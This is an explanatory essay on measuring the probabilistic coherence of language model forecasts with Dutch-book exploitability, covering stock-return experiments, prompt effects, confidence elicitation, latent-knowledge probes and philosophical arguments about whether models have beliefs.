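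FutureSearch focuses on forecasts that obey the laws of probability but make no sense together. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. Together, these forecasts imply an 88% chance that Russia will invade Austria if it invades any such country. FutureSearch had a language model look for such conflicts in each agent's forecasts and revise them, and it measured inconsistency by how far the forecasts moved on average. The forecasts of the agent based on Claude Opus 5 moved by 0.96 percentage points, and it was also the most accurate of the nine agents. Those of the agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 2.04 points, and it was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Differences in consistency were statistically significant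 for 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 pairs for differences in Brier score on 1,430 questions.

However, no bettor could guarantee a profit from the forecasts of 8% and 7%, and the reviewing model has to use some knowledge of Russia and Austria to spot the problem. Its revisions therefore partly measure how far an agent's forecasts are from what the reviewer finds plausible, and a well-informed reviewer will tend to disagree most with the least accurate agents.

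## Dutch books against fifteen language models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen language models about stock returns, the percentage a stock gains or loses in one trading day. Because the questions are all about numbers, arithmetic determines how the answers must fit together. This avoids a problem with questions about invasions and elections, where the tester has to work out which questions are logically related and may get it wrong. Andrews and Sarkar then used the linear program to calculate the exploitability of the answers.

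### Fourteen questions about one day

Some stocks normally move much more than others, so Andrews and Sarkar divide each return by the standard deviation of that stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days. They then split the results at −1, 0 and 1 into four ranges: a large fall (more than one standard deviation), a small fall, a small rise and a large rise.

Tomorrow's return must land in exactly one of these four ranges. Any set of ranges is an event. For example, "the stock falls" consists of the two lower ranges. There are 16 possible sets, and excluding the empty set, which can't happen, and the full set, which must, leaves 14 events. The incidence matrix has 14 rows, one per event, and four columns, one per range. The definitions determine every entry, so filling it in doesn't require the language models that Paleka and colleagues needed to check their questions.

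Two days have 16 possible outcomes and 65,534 events, far too many to ask about, so Andrews and Sarkar selected some. They kept the 14 questions for each day and added questions about pairs of days. To write these, they split each day's outcomes in two in six ways: up or down, a large move or a small one, and each of the four ranges against the other three. Each split gives four combinations for a pair of days, such as up on both days, or up and then down, so every pair adds 24 events. The panels for three and four days also include patterns of rises and falls across three or more days. The panels for one, two, three and four days contain 14, 52, 122 and 248 events, and each includes all the events in the shorter ones.

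The sample consists of 100 stock-days, with two stocks on each of 50 dates between 15 August and 23 December 2025. The prompt listed the stock's last 60 scaled returns with their dates, but not its name, and asked for a probability to four decimal places.

Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session, so the model couldn't see its other answers. They chose this setup because it resembles ordinary use, in which different people ask related questions in different conversations. Every session began with the same instruction, describing the model as a probabilistic forecaster. Andrews had recommended keeping the role fixed, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

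### A bet on three answers

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the score with a particularly incoherent set of answers. The model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000, a small rise 0.3833, and "a small fall or a small rise" 0.8167. The first two add up to 0.7833, so a ticket on the combined event costs more than the two separate tickets together. The bettor buys a ticket that pays one dollar on each separate event and sells one on the combined event. The table gives her profit in cents.

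| Return | Small fall, bought at 40.00 | Small rise, bought at 38.33 | Either, sold at 81.67 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall | −40.00 | −38.33 | +81.67 | +3.34 |
| Small fall | +60.00 | −38.33 | −18.33 | +3.34 |
| Small rise | −40.00 | +61.67 | −18.33 | +3.34 |
| Large rise | −40.00 | −38.33 | +81.67 | +3.34 |

Her stakes total three dollars, so she makes 1.113 cents per dollar staked, and the exploitability is 0.01113. Betting on the other eleven answers would not improve her return. The nearest coherent forecasts raise the first two probabilities by 1.113 percentage points and lower the third by the same amount.

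### A hundredfold spread

Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025, shortly before the first date in the sample. Andrews and Sarkar asked it each question five times, scored each round of answers separately and averaged the scores. The mean guaranteed profit was 0.002067 per dollar staked, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on six.

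These errors are small. At an exploitability of 0.002, changing each answer by at most 0.2 percentage points would make the whole set coherent, and few people would decide differently over so small a change. Rounding to four decimal places can't explain the errors, though, since it could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. GPT-OSS-120B was also a favourable case. Andrews and Sarkar made it their main model partly because it had seemed unusually coherent in earlier trials.

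The other fourteen models answered each question once. They included five Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and several open models. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest exploitability of the fifteen. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.1994, nearly a hundred times that of GPT-OSS-120B. True probabilities are always coherent, so on an average stock-day at least one of Mistral Small 3.2's 14 answers was about 20 percentage points or more from the true probability, whatever that probability was.

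Brier scores varied much less, from 0.1966 for the most accurate model to 0.2157 for the least. But the contrast between a hundredfold range and a 10% range is misleading, because even a perfect forecaster can't get a Brier score near zero on stock returns. If an event has a true probability of q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is due to chance, and only the second depends on the forecaster. If scaled returns follow a bell curve, the four ranges have probabilities of about 16%, 34%, 34% and 16%. A forecaster who stated exactly the right probability for all 14 events would still have an expected score of about 0.205, and one who was wrong by ten percentage points on every event would score only 0.01 more. Exploitability has no such floor, so the ratios between forecasters look much larger than they do with this score.

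A fairer comparison is how many pairs of models each measure can tell apart. Of the 105 pairs among the fifteen models, 101 had a statistically significant difference in exploitability, but only 32 had one in Brier score. Luck affects the Brier scores a lot because they depend on the actual returns on 100 stock-days, whereas exploitability doesn't depend on the returns.

More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.9143, higher than any of the overall correlations that Paleka and colleagues found. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.97, but it treats the fifteen models as independent, and eight of them come from two companies' recent product lines. Some of the correlation is automatic, because a very incoherent model must have some forecasts far from the true probabilities, and those forecasts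 worsen its expected Brier score.

### Whether the models already knew the returns

Some of the models tested may have been trained on text that reported the outcomes they were forecasting, though GPT-OSS-120B can't have been. The last forecast date was 23 December 2025. The training data for GPT-5.6 Sol run to 16 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, which were also tested.

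Finance researchers call this problem lookahead bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that training data often contain both a news story and later articles about the market's reaction. A model may therefore learn that a company's shares soared after it announced a loan, and repeat the rise as though it were a prediction. In *DatedGPT* (2026), models trained on later text consistently predicted stock returns from news better than versions that were not. For one model, the Sharpe ratio, which compares a portfolio's return with its risk, rose from 3.20 to 3.65.

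Andrews and Sarkar's prompt makes this kind of recall difficult because it doesn't name the company. But it shows the dates, so a model that had memorized a market-wide fall on a certain day could predict that an unnamed stock had fallen too. A model that had memorized every return would answer only 0 or 1, giving it a perfect Brier score and an exploitability of zero. Leaked outcomes could therefore improve both measures and strengthen the correlation between them. This probably didn't happen on a large scale, since even the best Brier score, 0.1966, is about what a forecaster might get by knowing only the usual odds.

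### Questions that join stocks or days

To test more complicated questions, Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks at once. They asked the usual 14 questions about each stock and 16 more about both, one for every combination of ranges. Adding the second stock made the answers less coherent, even when Andrews and Sarkar scored only the 14 questions about one stock.

Scoring both stocks' separate questions together gives the larger of the two individual scores. Without a question that mentions both stocks, no rule connects their prices, so the bettor does best by betting only on the stock whose answers are easier to exploit. The joint questions add such rules. For example, the chance that stock A has a large fall must equal the sum of the chances that it does so while stock B has a large fall, a small fall, a small rise or a large rise. Adding the 16 joint questions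 raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024 on average, more than the entire baseline score.

Joint questions about several days also raised the score. Panels for different numbers of days are hard to compare because the prompt's introduction changes with the number of days. For no obvious reason, the model's answers about tomorrow were more coherent when the introduction mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two. Comparing separate and joint questions for the same number of days avoids this problem.

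Some of these increases might come just from asking more questions, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Each set had eight events, four of them ranges for one stock and four of them combinations with the other stock. In a "linked" set, the four combinations covered every way one range could occur, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In a "dispersed" set, each combination belonged to a different range and only had to be no more likely than that range. Linked sets scored 0.00097 higher on average. In a similar comparison across two days, they scored 0.0021 higher.

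This confirms that both the number of questions and the relations between them matter. It doesn't show that the model reasons worse about linked events, because an exact sum is harder to satisfy than an upper limit. A forecaster who made the same small errors on every question would also score worse on the linked sets.

### Repeating the questions and asking them together

If the incoherence came from random variation between answers, averaging several answers to each question should remove much of it. Averaging can't make exploitability worse than its average over the separate rounds. Any fixed set of stakes earns the same against the average prices as it earns on average across the rounds, and the bettor could only gain by choosing new stakes for each round. But averaging five rounds helped GPT-OSS-120B only modestly, because its errors are mostly stable, with 95% of its answers identical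 in all five.

That isn't true of every forecaster. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their GPT-5.1 forecaster, violations of the rule that a broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one it includes fell by 53%. Squared errors on sets of outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 100% fell by 42%, which means the typical gap shrank by about 24%. Their forecaster's news searches may turn up different articles in different runs, whereas GPT-OSS-120B received the same 60 numbers every time.

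Asking all 14 questions in one prompt worked much better, reducing exploitability almost to zero, and rounding could account for most of what remained. Asking about an event together with its complement also helped. Pairing more loosely connected events, such as two that merely overlap, made the answers less coherent than asking about each event alone. Grouping questions therefore seems to help only when the logical relation between them is obvious.

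*From Prompts to Posteriors* found a similar contrast outside finance, using 30 groups of related forecasting questions on topics such as politics and film ratings. When three models answered in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule allowed a Dutch book on more than half the groups. In a single dialogue, the share of groups allowing one fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model.

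These models can evidently apply the rules of probability when they see all the relevant questions together. With all 14 events listed, a model only needs to choose probabilities for the four ranges and add them up. When the questions arrive separately, it has to choose the same four probabilities each time without a record of its earlier choices. Few users will list every related event before asking about the one that interests them, so the result for separate sessions better reflects what they will encounter.

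### Names, headlines and phone batteries

Andrews and Sarkar also varied the information in the prompt while keeping the 14 questions and the separate sessions. Telling the model how many of the past 60 returns fell in each range made its answers significantly more coherent. Instructing it to count these returns itself, start from the proportions and apply its judgement made the answers much less coherent. This is surprising, because a model that simply reported the proportions would have an exploitability of zero. Perhaps the model counted differently in different sessions, or adjusted the proportions differently for each question.

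Naming the company made the models slightly more exploitable, and adding a news headline about it made them much more so. A headline can be a good reason to change a forecast, since a large fall may be more likely if a company has just lost a major customer. But the probabilities of the other ranges must then decrease by the same total, and a model answering one question at a time can easily raise one probability without lowering the rest.

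In the last group of experiments, the prompt included one of seven remarks from the person asking for the forecast, worded the same way for all 14 questions. The person said they had drunk coffee that morning, had invested about 10% of their savings in the company, were scared about the stock, loved gambling, felt optimistic, had a phone battery at 70%, or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Andrews and Sarkar list every remark except the one about gambling as significantly increasing incoherence. The gut feeling and the optimism had the largest effects, and irrelevant details could raise exploitability about tenfold.

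A small shift in both answers towards the same number is enough to cause an increase of this size. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event 40% and its complement 60%, and mentioning 70% moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 43% and 61%, which add up to 104%, and the exploitability is 0.02, ten times the baseline. Andrews and Sarkar don't show that the model's answers shifted this way, but any remark that makes every event seem more likely will have a similar effect.

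Some of the remarks might be informative, since an optimistic investor may know something about the company. A forecaster could reasonably take that into account, but should do so consistently across the 14 answers. A remark about a phone battery gives no reason to change any of them.

### Returns in two, five and ten years

Because the score can be computed without outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar could also apply it to forecasts of future returns. They asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's one-day return on the first trading day after the second, fifth or tenth anniversary of the forecast date. The model had to assume that the stock would still be listed, so both sides would get their stakes back if it wasn't.

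| Time ahead | Mean guaranteed profit per dollar | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.0080 | 0.0064 to 0.0099 |
| 5 years | 0.0070 | 0.0056 to 0.0088 |
| 10 years | 0.0077 | 0.0060 to 0.0096 |

All three figures are between three and four times the baseline for the next day, but they don't rise as the date gets further away. A single day's return is hardly more uncertain ten years ahead than two, so there was little reason to expect a trend. The increase over the baseline may be due more to the prompts than to how far away the date is. These prompts were longer, had to explain the anniversary and the condition about survival, and warned the model not to give the cumulative return over the intervening years.

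### Other subjects and later models

Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that results for scaled stock returns may not hold for other subjects. They ran the prompt experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B and haven't shown that the fifteen models would keep the same order under a different prompt. This gap is serious because one irrelevant remark can raise a model's score tenfold, and the highest and lowest model scores differ by a factor of a hundred. The scores also depend on which events they chose.

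Dragonevskiy applied the same measure to small open models on other questions and found large guaranteed profits, up to 0.15 per dollar, when the bettor could use negations or differently formatted versions of a question.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the stock-return test for later models. The closest substitute is *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, also with a separate call for every question. In one kind of problem, the model is shown how often a news source's past reports were correct and asked how likely a new claim from that source is to be true. Other calls ask how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful or careless. Suppose a model's answers put the chance that the source is careful at 60%, and the chance that the claim is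 true at 90% if the source is careful and 40% if it is careless. These answers imply a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% that the claim is true, and the model's direct answer should match. Paleka and colleagues called the same rule "expected evidence".

The direct and implied answers differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, the average gap was equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50%. Potash didn't calculate a guaranteed profit, so these figures aren't comparable with those for stock returns, but they also suggest that current models differ greatly.

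Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate stable inconsistencies from noise. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large average gaps. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over wordings would remove much of the inconsistency. Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to persist, as GPT-OSS-120B's errors did when Andrews and Sarkar repeated their questions.

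Potash could calculate the correct probability for every problem, so he could also check whether inconsistency predicted error within a single model. It did for all seven models, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. As with the stock returns, part of this correlation is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the result means that a user of one model could treat a large gap between two answers as a warning about those particular answers, which a correlation across fifteen models doesn't establish.

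## Which of a model's answers count as its beliefs

A bettor trades against probabilities that a researcher has to elicit from the model. Elicitation involves choosing how to word the question, what format the answer should take, which questions to ask together, and how to turn the output into a probability. A sure loss for the model may therefore come from contradictory beliefs or from these choices. For example, if an irrelevant remark in the prompt makes a model ten times as exploitable, the remark may have changed how the model answers without changing its beliefs.

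### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared three ways to measure a model's confidence, mainly on the open reasoning model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. In the first, the model answers a question and then states the probability that its answer is correct. In the second, the researcher asks the model whether a proposed answer is true or false, and calculates how much of the probability for the next word goes to "True" rather than "False". In the third, the model answers the same question 16 times, and its confidence in an answer is the share of samples that give it. If 12 of the 16 samples say "Paris", its confidence in Paris is 75%.

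The third procedure measures belief only if a model's credence in an answer equals the share of samples that give it. Matta and colleagues state this assumption and note that other researchers usually leave it unstated. It isn't obviously true, since a person who is 75% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia will say "Canberra" every time. The shares also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. If a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, those become 69% and 31% at 0.5, the temperature that Matta and colleagues used, although the model hasn't changed.

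One of their checks uses questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Who is married to the director of this film?" They also ask the second step alone, supplying the director's name. That question should be easier, so the model's confidence shouldn't be lower than for the full question. The table compares stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers on this check and three others.

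| Check | Stated confidence | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with more confidence in the full question than in its second step | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Average gap between confidence in the full question and the product for its two steps | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| Average change in confidence when the wording changes | 0.025 | 0.163 |
| Average gap between 1 and the total confidence in all the different answers to a question | 5.055 | 0 |

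Stated confidence does better on the first three checks only because it is nearly always close to 100%. A model that always states 100% confidence never gives a full question higher confidence than its second step, never changes its confidence after a rewording, and satisfies the product rule because 1 × 1 = 1.

In the last check, when the model's samples contained different answers to the same question, its stated confidences in them added up to far more than 100%. If it were certain of six rival answers, a bettor could sell it six tickets, each paying $1 if its answer is right, for a total of $6. The bettor would pay out at most $1, for a guaranteed profit of at least $5, or 83 cents per dollar staked. Agreement among samples can't fail this check, because the shares of samples giving each answer always add up to 100%. Both procedures therefore pass some checks for reasons unrelated to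 the model's beliefs.

The samples do contain more information about which answers are right. If one picks a correct and an incorrect answer at random, the correct one has the higher confidence about 82% of the time with samples, compared with 56% and 60% for the other two procedures, which is little better than chance.

Matta and colleagues reason that a violation shows either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the procedure misreports them. They propose to attribute a violation to the beliefs when the procedure gives stable results for reworded questions. Agreement among samples isn't stable, since rewording a question changed it by an average of 16 percentage points. Their own criterion therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the 31.0% reflects real incoherence in the model.

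Chance could also produce many of the violations. Suppose a model's credence is exactly 80% for both the full question and its second step. With 16 samples of each, the full question will get the higher share about 41% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that noise isn't responsible, because taking more samples increased the differences between rewordings. But that comparison didn't involve the two-step questions.

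A coherent model can also fail the check. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Smith directed the film and knows whom Smith married. The director was Jones, whose spouse the model doesn't know. The model will be confident about the full question but unsure when the researcher asks about Jones's spouse. Its answer to the full question is wrong, but its beliefs don't contradict each other and no bettor could exploit them. Some unknown part of the 31.0% is therefore factual error. For five other models, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of seven to nine points, which are too large to rank the models.

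### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy argues that a model's answers can depend on how a question is worded even if its training succeeds perfectly. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who always affirms a certain statement, and half from an author who always denies it. The first writes formally 70% of the time and casually 30% of the time, and the second does the reverse. If a question about the statement is worded formally, there is a 70% chance that the first author is writing, so a perfect predictor of this text should assign a 70% probability to the next words affirming the statement. For a casual question, the probability should be 30%.

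If these numbers are prices, a bettor can buy a ticket on the statement for 30 cents by asking casually and sell one for 70 cents by asking formally. The payouts cancel, so she keeps 40 cents per pair of tickets, or 20 cents per dollar of total stake. A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't prevent this loss, because the model already predicts the text as well as anything could.

A model that answers differently when a statement is phrased formally or casually has arguably made no mistake, because style is evidence about the author and a good reasoner takes evidence into account. Dragonevskiy accepts this but argues that style stops being evidence once people start using the model, because a user's choice of style has no bearing on whether the statement is true. The company that deploys the model wants the same answer in both styles, but training on text prediction never compares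 the model's answers across styles.

The counter-reply is convincing as a warning to users, but it doesn't show that the model has contradictory beliefs. The 70% and 30% are correct answers to two different questions, what a formal text will say next and what a casual one will. The argument also covers only training to predict text. Companies train their chatbots further to give useful answers, and only experiments can show how much of the gap remains after that training.

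Andrews advises keeping the model in one role throughout a test. Within that role, the model should give the same answer to different descriptions of the same problem, and Andrews counts any difference as a violation. This doesn't fully settle which answers count as the model's beliefs, because in the two-author case the style is both part of the wording and a clue to who is speaking. Stating the role explicitly should weaken that clue. If the answers still change with the style, the model fails by Andrews's standard.

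### Coherent probabilities behind incoherent answers

Incoherent answers can also come from coherent probabilities that the model reports badly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and three other models of its time about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined each model's answers into sums that should equal zero. One of these was

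P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B),

which has two plus signs and two minus signs, counting the first term as a plus. Another was

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B),

which has one more plus than minus. In people's answers, sums of the first kind average about zero, sums with one extra plus come out too high, and sums with two extra pluses come out about twice as far off. The models' answers followed a similar pattern.

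Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory from psychology called the Bayesian Sampler. It supposes that the mind has a coherent probability p for an event but can consult it only by drawing a few samples. Because a few samples are weak evidence, the mind moves its answer towards 50%. With N samples and a prior of strength β, the average answer is

(N × p + β) / (N + 2β).

With eight samples and β = 1, the average answer is 0.8p + 0.1, where p is the underlying probability. If the underlying probabilities are 30% for A, 20% for "B but not A", and 50% for "A or B", the answers will average 34%, 26% and 50%. A bettor who sells the first two tickets for a total of 60 cents and buys the third for 50 makes 10 cents, even though the underlying probabilities are coherent. Averaging repeated answers wouldn't remove this error, because every answer moves towards 50%.

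A rival theory is that the pattern comes from noise in reading the samples. If the mind misreads one sample in ten, its average answer is again 0.8p + 0.1, so we can't tell from the averages which theory is right. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because they see a mathematical parallel between predicting the next word and Bayesian inference, but they present the connection as a conjecture.

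They also asked each question five times, and found that answers varied most when their average was near 50%. Both theories predict this, but answers on a scale from 0 to 1 tend to vary less near the ends anyway. A harder test would stretch every answer away from 50% by the same factor. If either theory is right, one factor should bring all the sums close to zero.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

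If a model's answers are a poor guide to its beliefs, a researcher could look inside the network instead. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find beliefs by looking for coherence. They gave a model each yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, twice, once with "Yes" added at the end and once with "No". They recorded the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, and subtracted the average for each word to reduce the effect of the word itself. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true.

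The probe never received the right answers. Instead, the training method, contrast-consistent search, minimised the average of

(y + n − 1)² + (the smaller of y and n)²,

where y is the probe's probability for the "Yes" text and n its probability for the "No" text. The first part is zero when a bettor can't profit from a question and its negation. A probe could achieve that by answering 50% every time, so the second part favours confident answers.

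Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on the right answers. In another test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrong answers. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. The probe seemed to have found something like knowledge that the model wasn't expressing.

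However, a probe that calls every truth false and every falsehood true satisfies the formula just as well. Burns and colleagues therefore had to use the right answers to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true" when they measured accuracy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can also satisfy the formula by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter Q. If y is 1 and n is 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, both parts of the formula are zero.

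The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many probes learned to distinguish the two words instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that these probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the text.

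Checking more laws of probability might rule out "Banana" and "Shed", but it wouldn't rule out Alice. A model that predicts what people write needs to represent what different people believe, and the beliefs of a political party or a convinced astrologer can be perfectly coherent. So testing for coherence can't show which of these beliefs, if any, are the model's own.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that works much better. The method searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and it penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same maths problem as true. The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3 models with these labels, with Burns and colleagues' probes, and with labels from people or an answer key.

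| Task | Probe | Wen and colleagues' labels | Labels from people or an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The penalty for contradictions accounts for only part of the results. Without it, accuracy on misconceptions was only moderately lower, though on the third task the search nearly always ended by giving everything the same label. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability more important. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work, but it defines coherence as the probability the model assigns to a whole set of answers, which is different from whether a bettor could exploit them.

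Mutual predictability leads the search to whichever concept comes most naturally to the model, which may not be the one the researcher wants. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, their method did no better than guessing. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes and a method similar to Wen and colleagues' that takes less compute on harder material. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. No method was reliable when some other feature stood out more than truth, when nearly all the training examples had the same label, or when some questions had no factual answer.

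### Whether an exploitable model can have beliefs

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that language models may be too incoherent to have beliefs. In his main example, events A and B can't both happen, and a model is undecided between three sets of probabilities.

| | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set (weight 40%) | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second set (weight 30%) | 10% | 20% | 30% |
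| Third set (weight 30%) | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Average answer | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each set is coherent, but a model that always outputs its most likely answer will give 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", because two of the sets share that last number. With tickets that pay $100, a bettor sells the first two for $70, buys the third for $30 and keeps $40 whatever happens. A person undecided in the same way would average the sets, and the averages are coherent. Goldstein concludes that the incoherence comes from the design of language models, which choose words by how likely they are to come next.

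Goldstein's title is too strong for this example. If one set had more than half the weight, the model's most likely answers would all come from that set, so they would be coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, which nearly always repeated its answers about stock returns, was only slightly exploitable. Exploitability also depends on how the answers are elicited. A researcher could let Goldstein's model pick its answers at random according to the weights, ask each question many times and average the results. This would give 21%, 25% and 46%, which no bettor can exploit.

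The argument that an incoherent model lacks beliefs relies on a common view in philosophy, that a system has beliefs if they best explain its behaviour. People are incoherent too, but Goldstein attributes their lapses to noise or to particular biases that interfere with a general tendency to act on beliefs and desires. He thinks the probabilities a model gives to words explain its behaviour better than beliefs do. But neurons also explain what people do, and that doesn't show that people have no beliefs. The best explanation of why the model gives those words those probabilities may still involve beliefs.

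One of several replies Goldstein considers is that each conversation creates a separate agent. Within a conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and stay consistent with them, which fits the evidence that models are much more coherent when related questions appear together. On this view, a Dutch book across separate conversations is like one against two people who disagree, and doesn't show that either is irrational. But this doesn't help a user who gets one answer today and a conflicting one tomorrow.

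Another reply is that the model has coherent internal beliefs, of the kind Burns and colleagues looked for. Goldstein objects that beliefs have to combine with desires to produce actions, whereas a model's internal probabilities lead to words without involving any desire. He grants that a network could in principle contain both beliefs and desires, but says its choices would still be exploitable.

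A model could also adjust its word probabilities to make its answers fit together, for instance by always giving "A or B" the sum of its answers for A and B. Goldstein expects training to discourage this, because it would make the model worse at predicting text. Training would discourage it less if the developer also rewarded coherent answers. He also suggests that a model might count as having beliefs if it behaves as coherently as people do. Researchers could compare their coherence by giving people and models the same questions.

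## Bets placed before and after new evidence

Most of the tests so far compare answers that a forecaster gives on the same information. A bettor can also trade before and after news arrives, which tests how the forecaster changes its mind. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, a person who learns Q and nothing else should set her new credence in P equal to her old conditional credence in P given Q. The philosopher David Lewis proved that a bettor can guarantee a profit against anyone who follows a different rule. Philosophers call the bettor's plan a diachronic Dutch book or a Dutch strategy. According to Michael Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Paul Teller publicised the proof in 1973 and credited Lewis, who published his own version only in 1999.

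### Three bets for ten cents

Let Q be the statement that a minister will resign on Friday, and P the statement that the government will call an early election. On Thursday, a forecaster gives Q a 50% chance. The forecaster also gives P a 60% chance if Q is true. But if the minister does resign, the forecaster will give P only a 40% chance.

On Thursday, the bettor sells the forecaster a conditional ticket on P given Q for 60 cents, which she refunds if the minister stays. She also sells the forecaster a fifth of a ticket on Q for 10 cents. If the minister resigns, she buys a ticket on P from the forecaster for 40 cents. The table gives her profit in cents.

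| Outcome | Conditional ticket, sold | Fifth of a ticket on Q, sold | Later ticket on P, bought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation and election | −40 | −10 | +60 | +10 |
| Resignation, no election | +60 | −10 | −40 | +10 |
| No resignation | 0 | +10 | no bet | +10 |

The two bets on P earn her 20 cents if the minister resigns and nothing otherwise. The bet on Q turns this into a smaller gain that is the same in both cases. In general, if the forecaster's later credence in P differs from its earlier conditional credence by d, and its credence in Q is q, she can guarantee a gain of d × q. She therefore gains little from a mistaken reaction to news that the forecaster thought very unlikely.

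The bettor must know on Thursday how the forecaster would react if the minister resigned, though she doesn't need to know whether he will. If the forecaster's later credence might be either 40% or 80%, she can't tell which side of the conditional bet to take. This is hard to know about a person but much easier with a language model, because a researcher can tell the model in a separate conversation that the minister has resigned and see what it answers.

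Sometimes the bettor needs to know even less. Catonini and Lanzani's *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* describes a theorem by Richard Pettigrew, which states that she can guarantee a profit exactly when today's credences are not a weighted average of the credences that might follow. In the Monty Hall game, for example, a contestant picks one of three doors and thinks it has a one-in-three chance of hiding the prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens another door with nothing behind it. Many people now give their own door a 50% chance, and would do so whichever door the host opened. A bettor can therefore buy a ticket from the contestant that pays $1 if the prize is behind the contestant's door, for 33 cents beforehand, and sell it back for 50 cents afterwards.

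### Must beliefs at different times agree?

The main objection to Lewis's argument is that credences held at different times don't have to fit together. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller, 2022) recounts David Christensen's 1991 comparison with a husband and wife who disagree about the weather and share a bank account. If he gives rain a 60% chance and she gives it 40%, a bettor can sell him a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 60 cents and buy the same ticket from her for 40. The couple loses 20 cents whatever the weather, but neither has to be irrational. Christensen thinks a person and her later self are in the same position.

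In William Talbott's example, someone who is sure what she ate for breakfast today expects to be much less sure in a year. A bettor could sell her a ticket on her breakfast now and buy it back for less next year, even though forgetting is not irrational.

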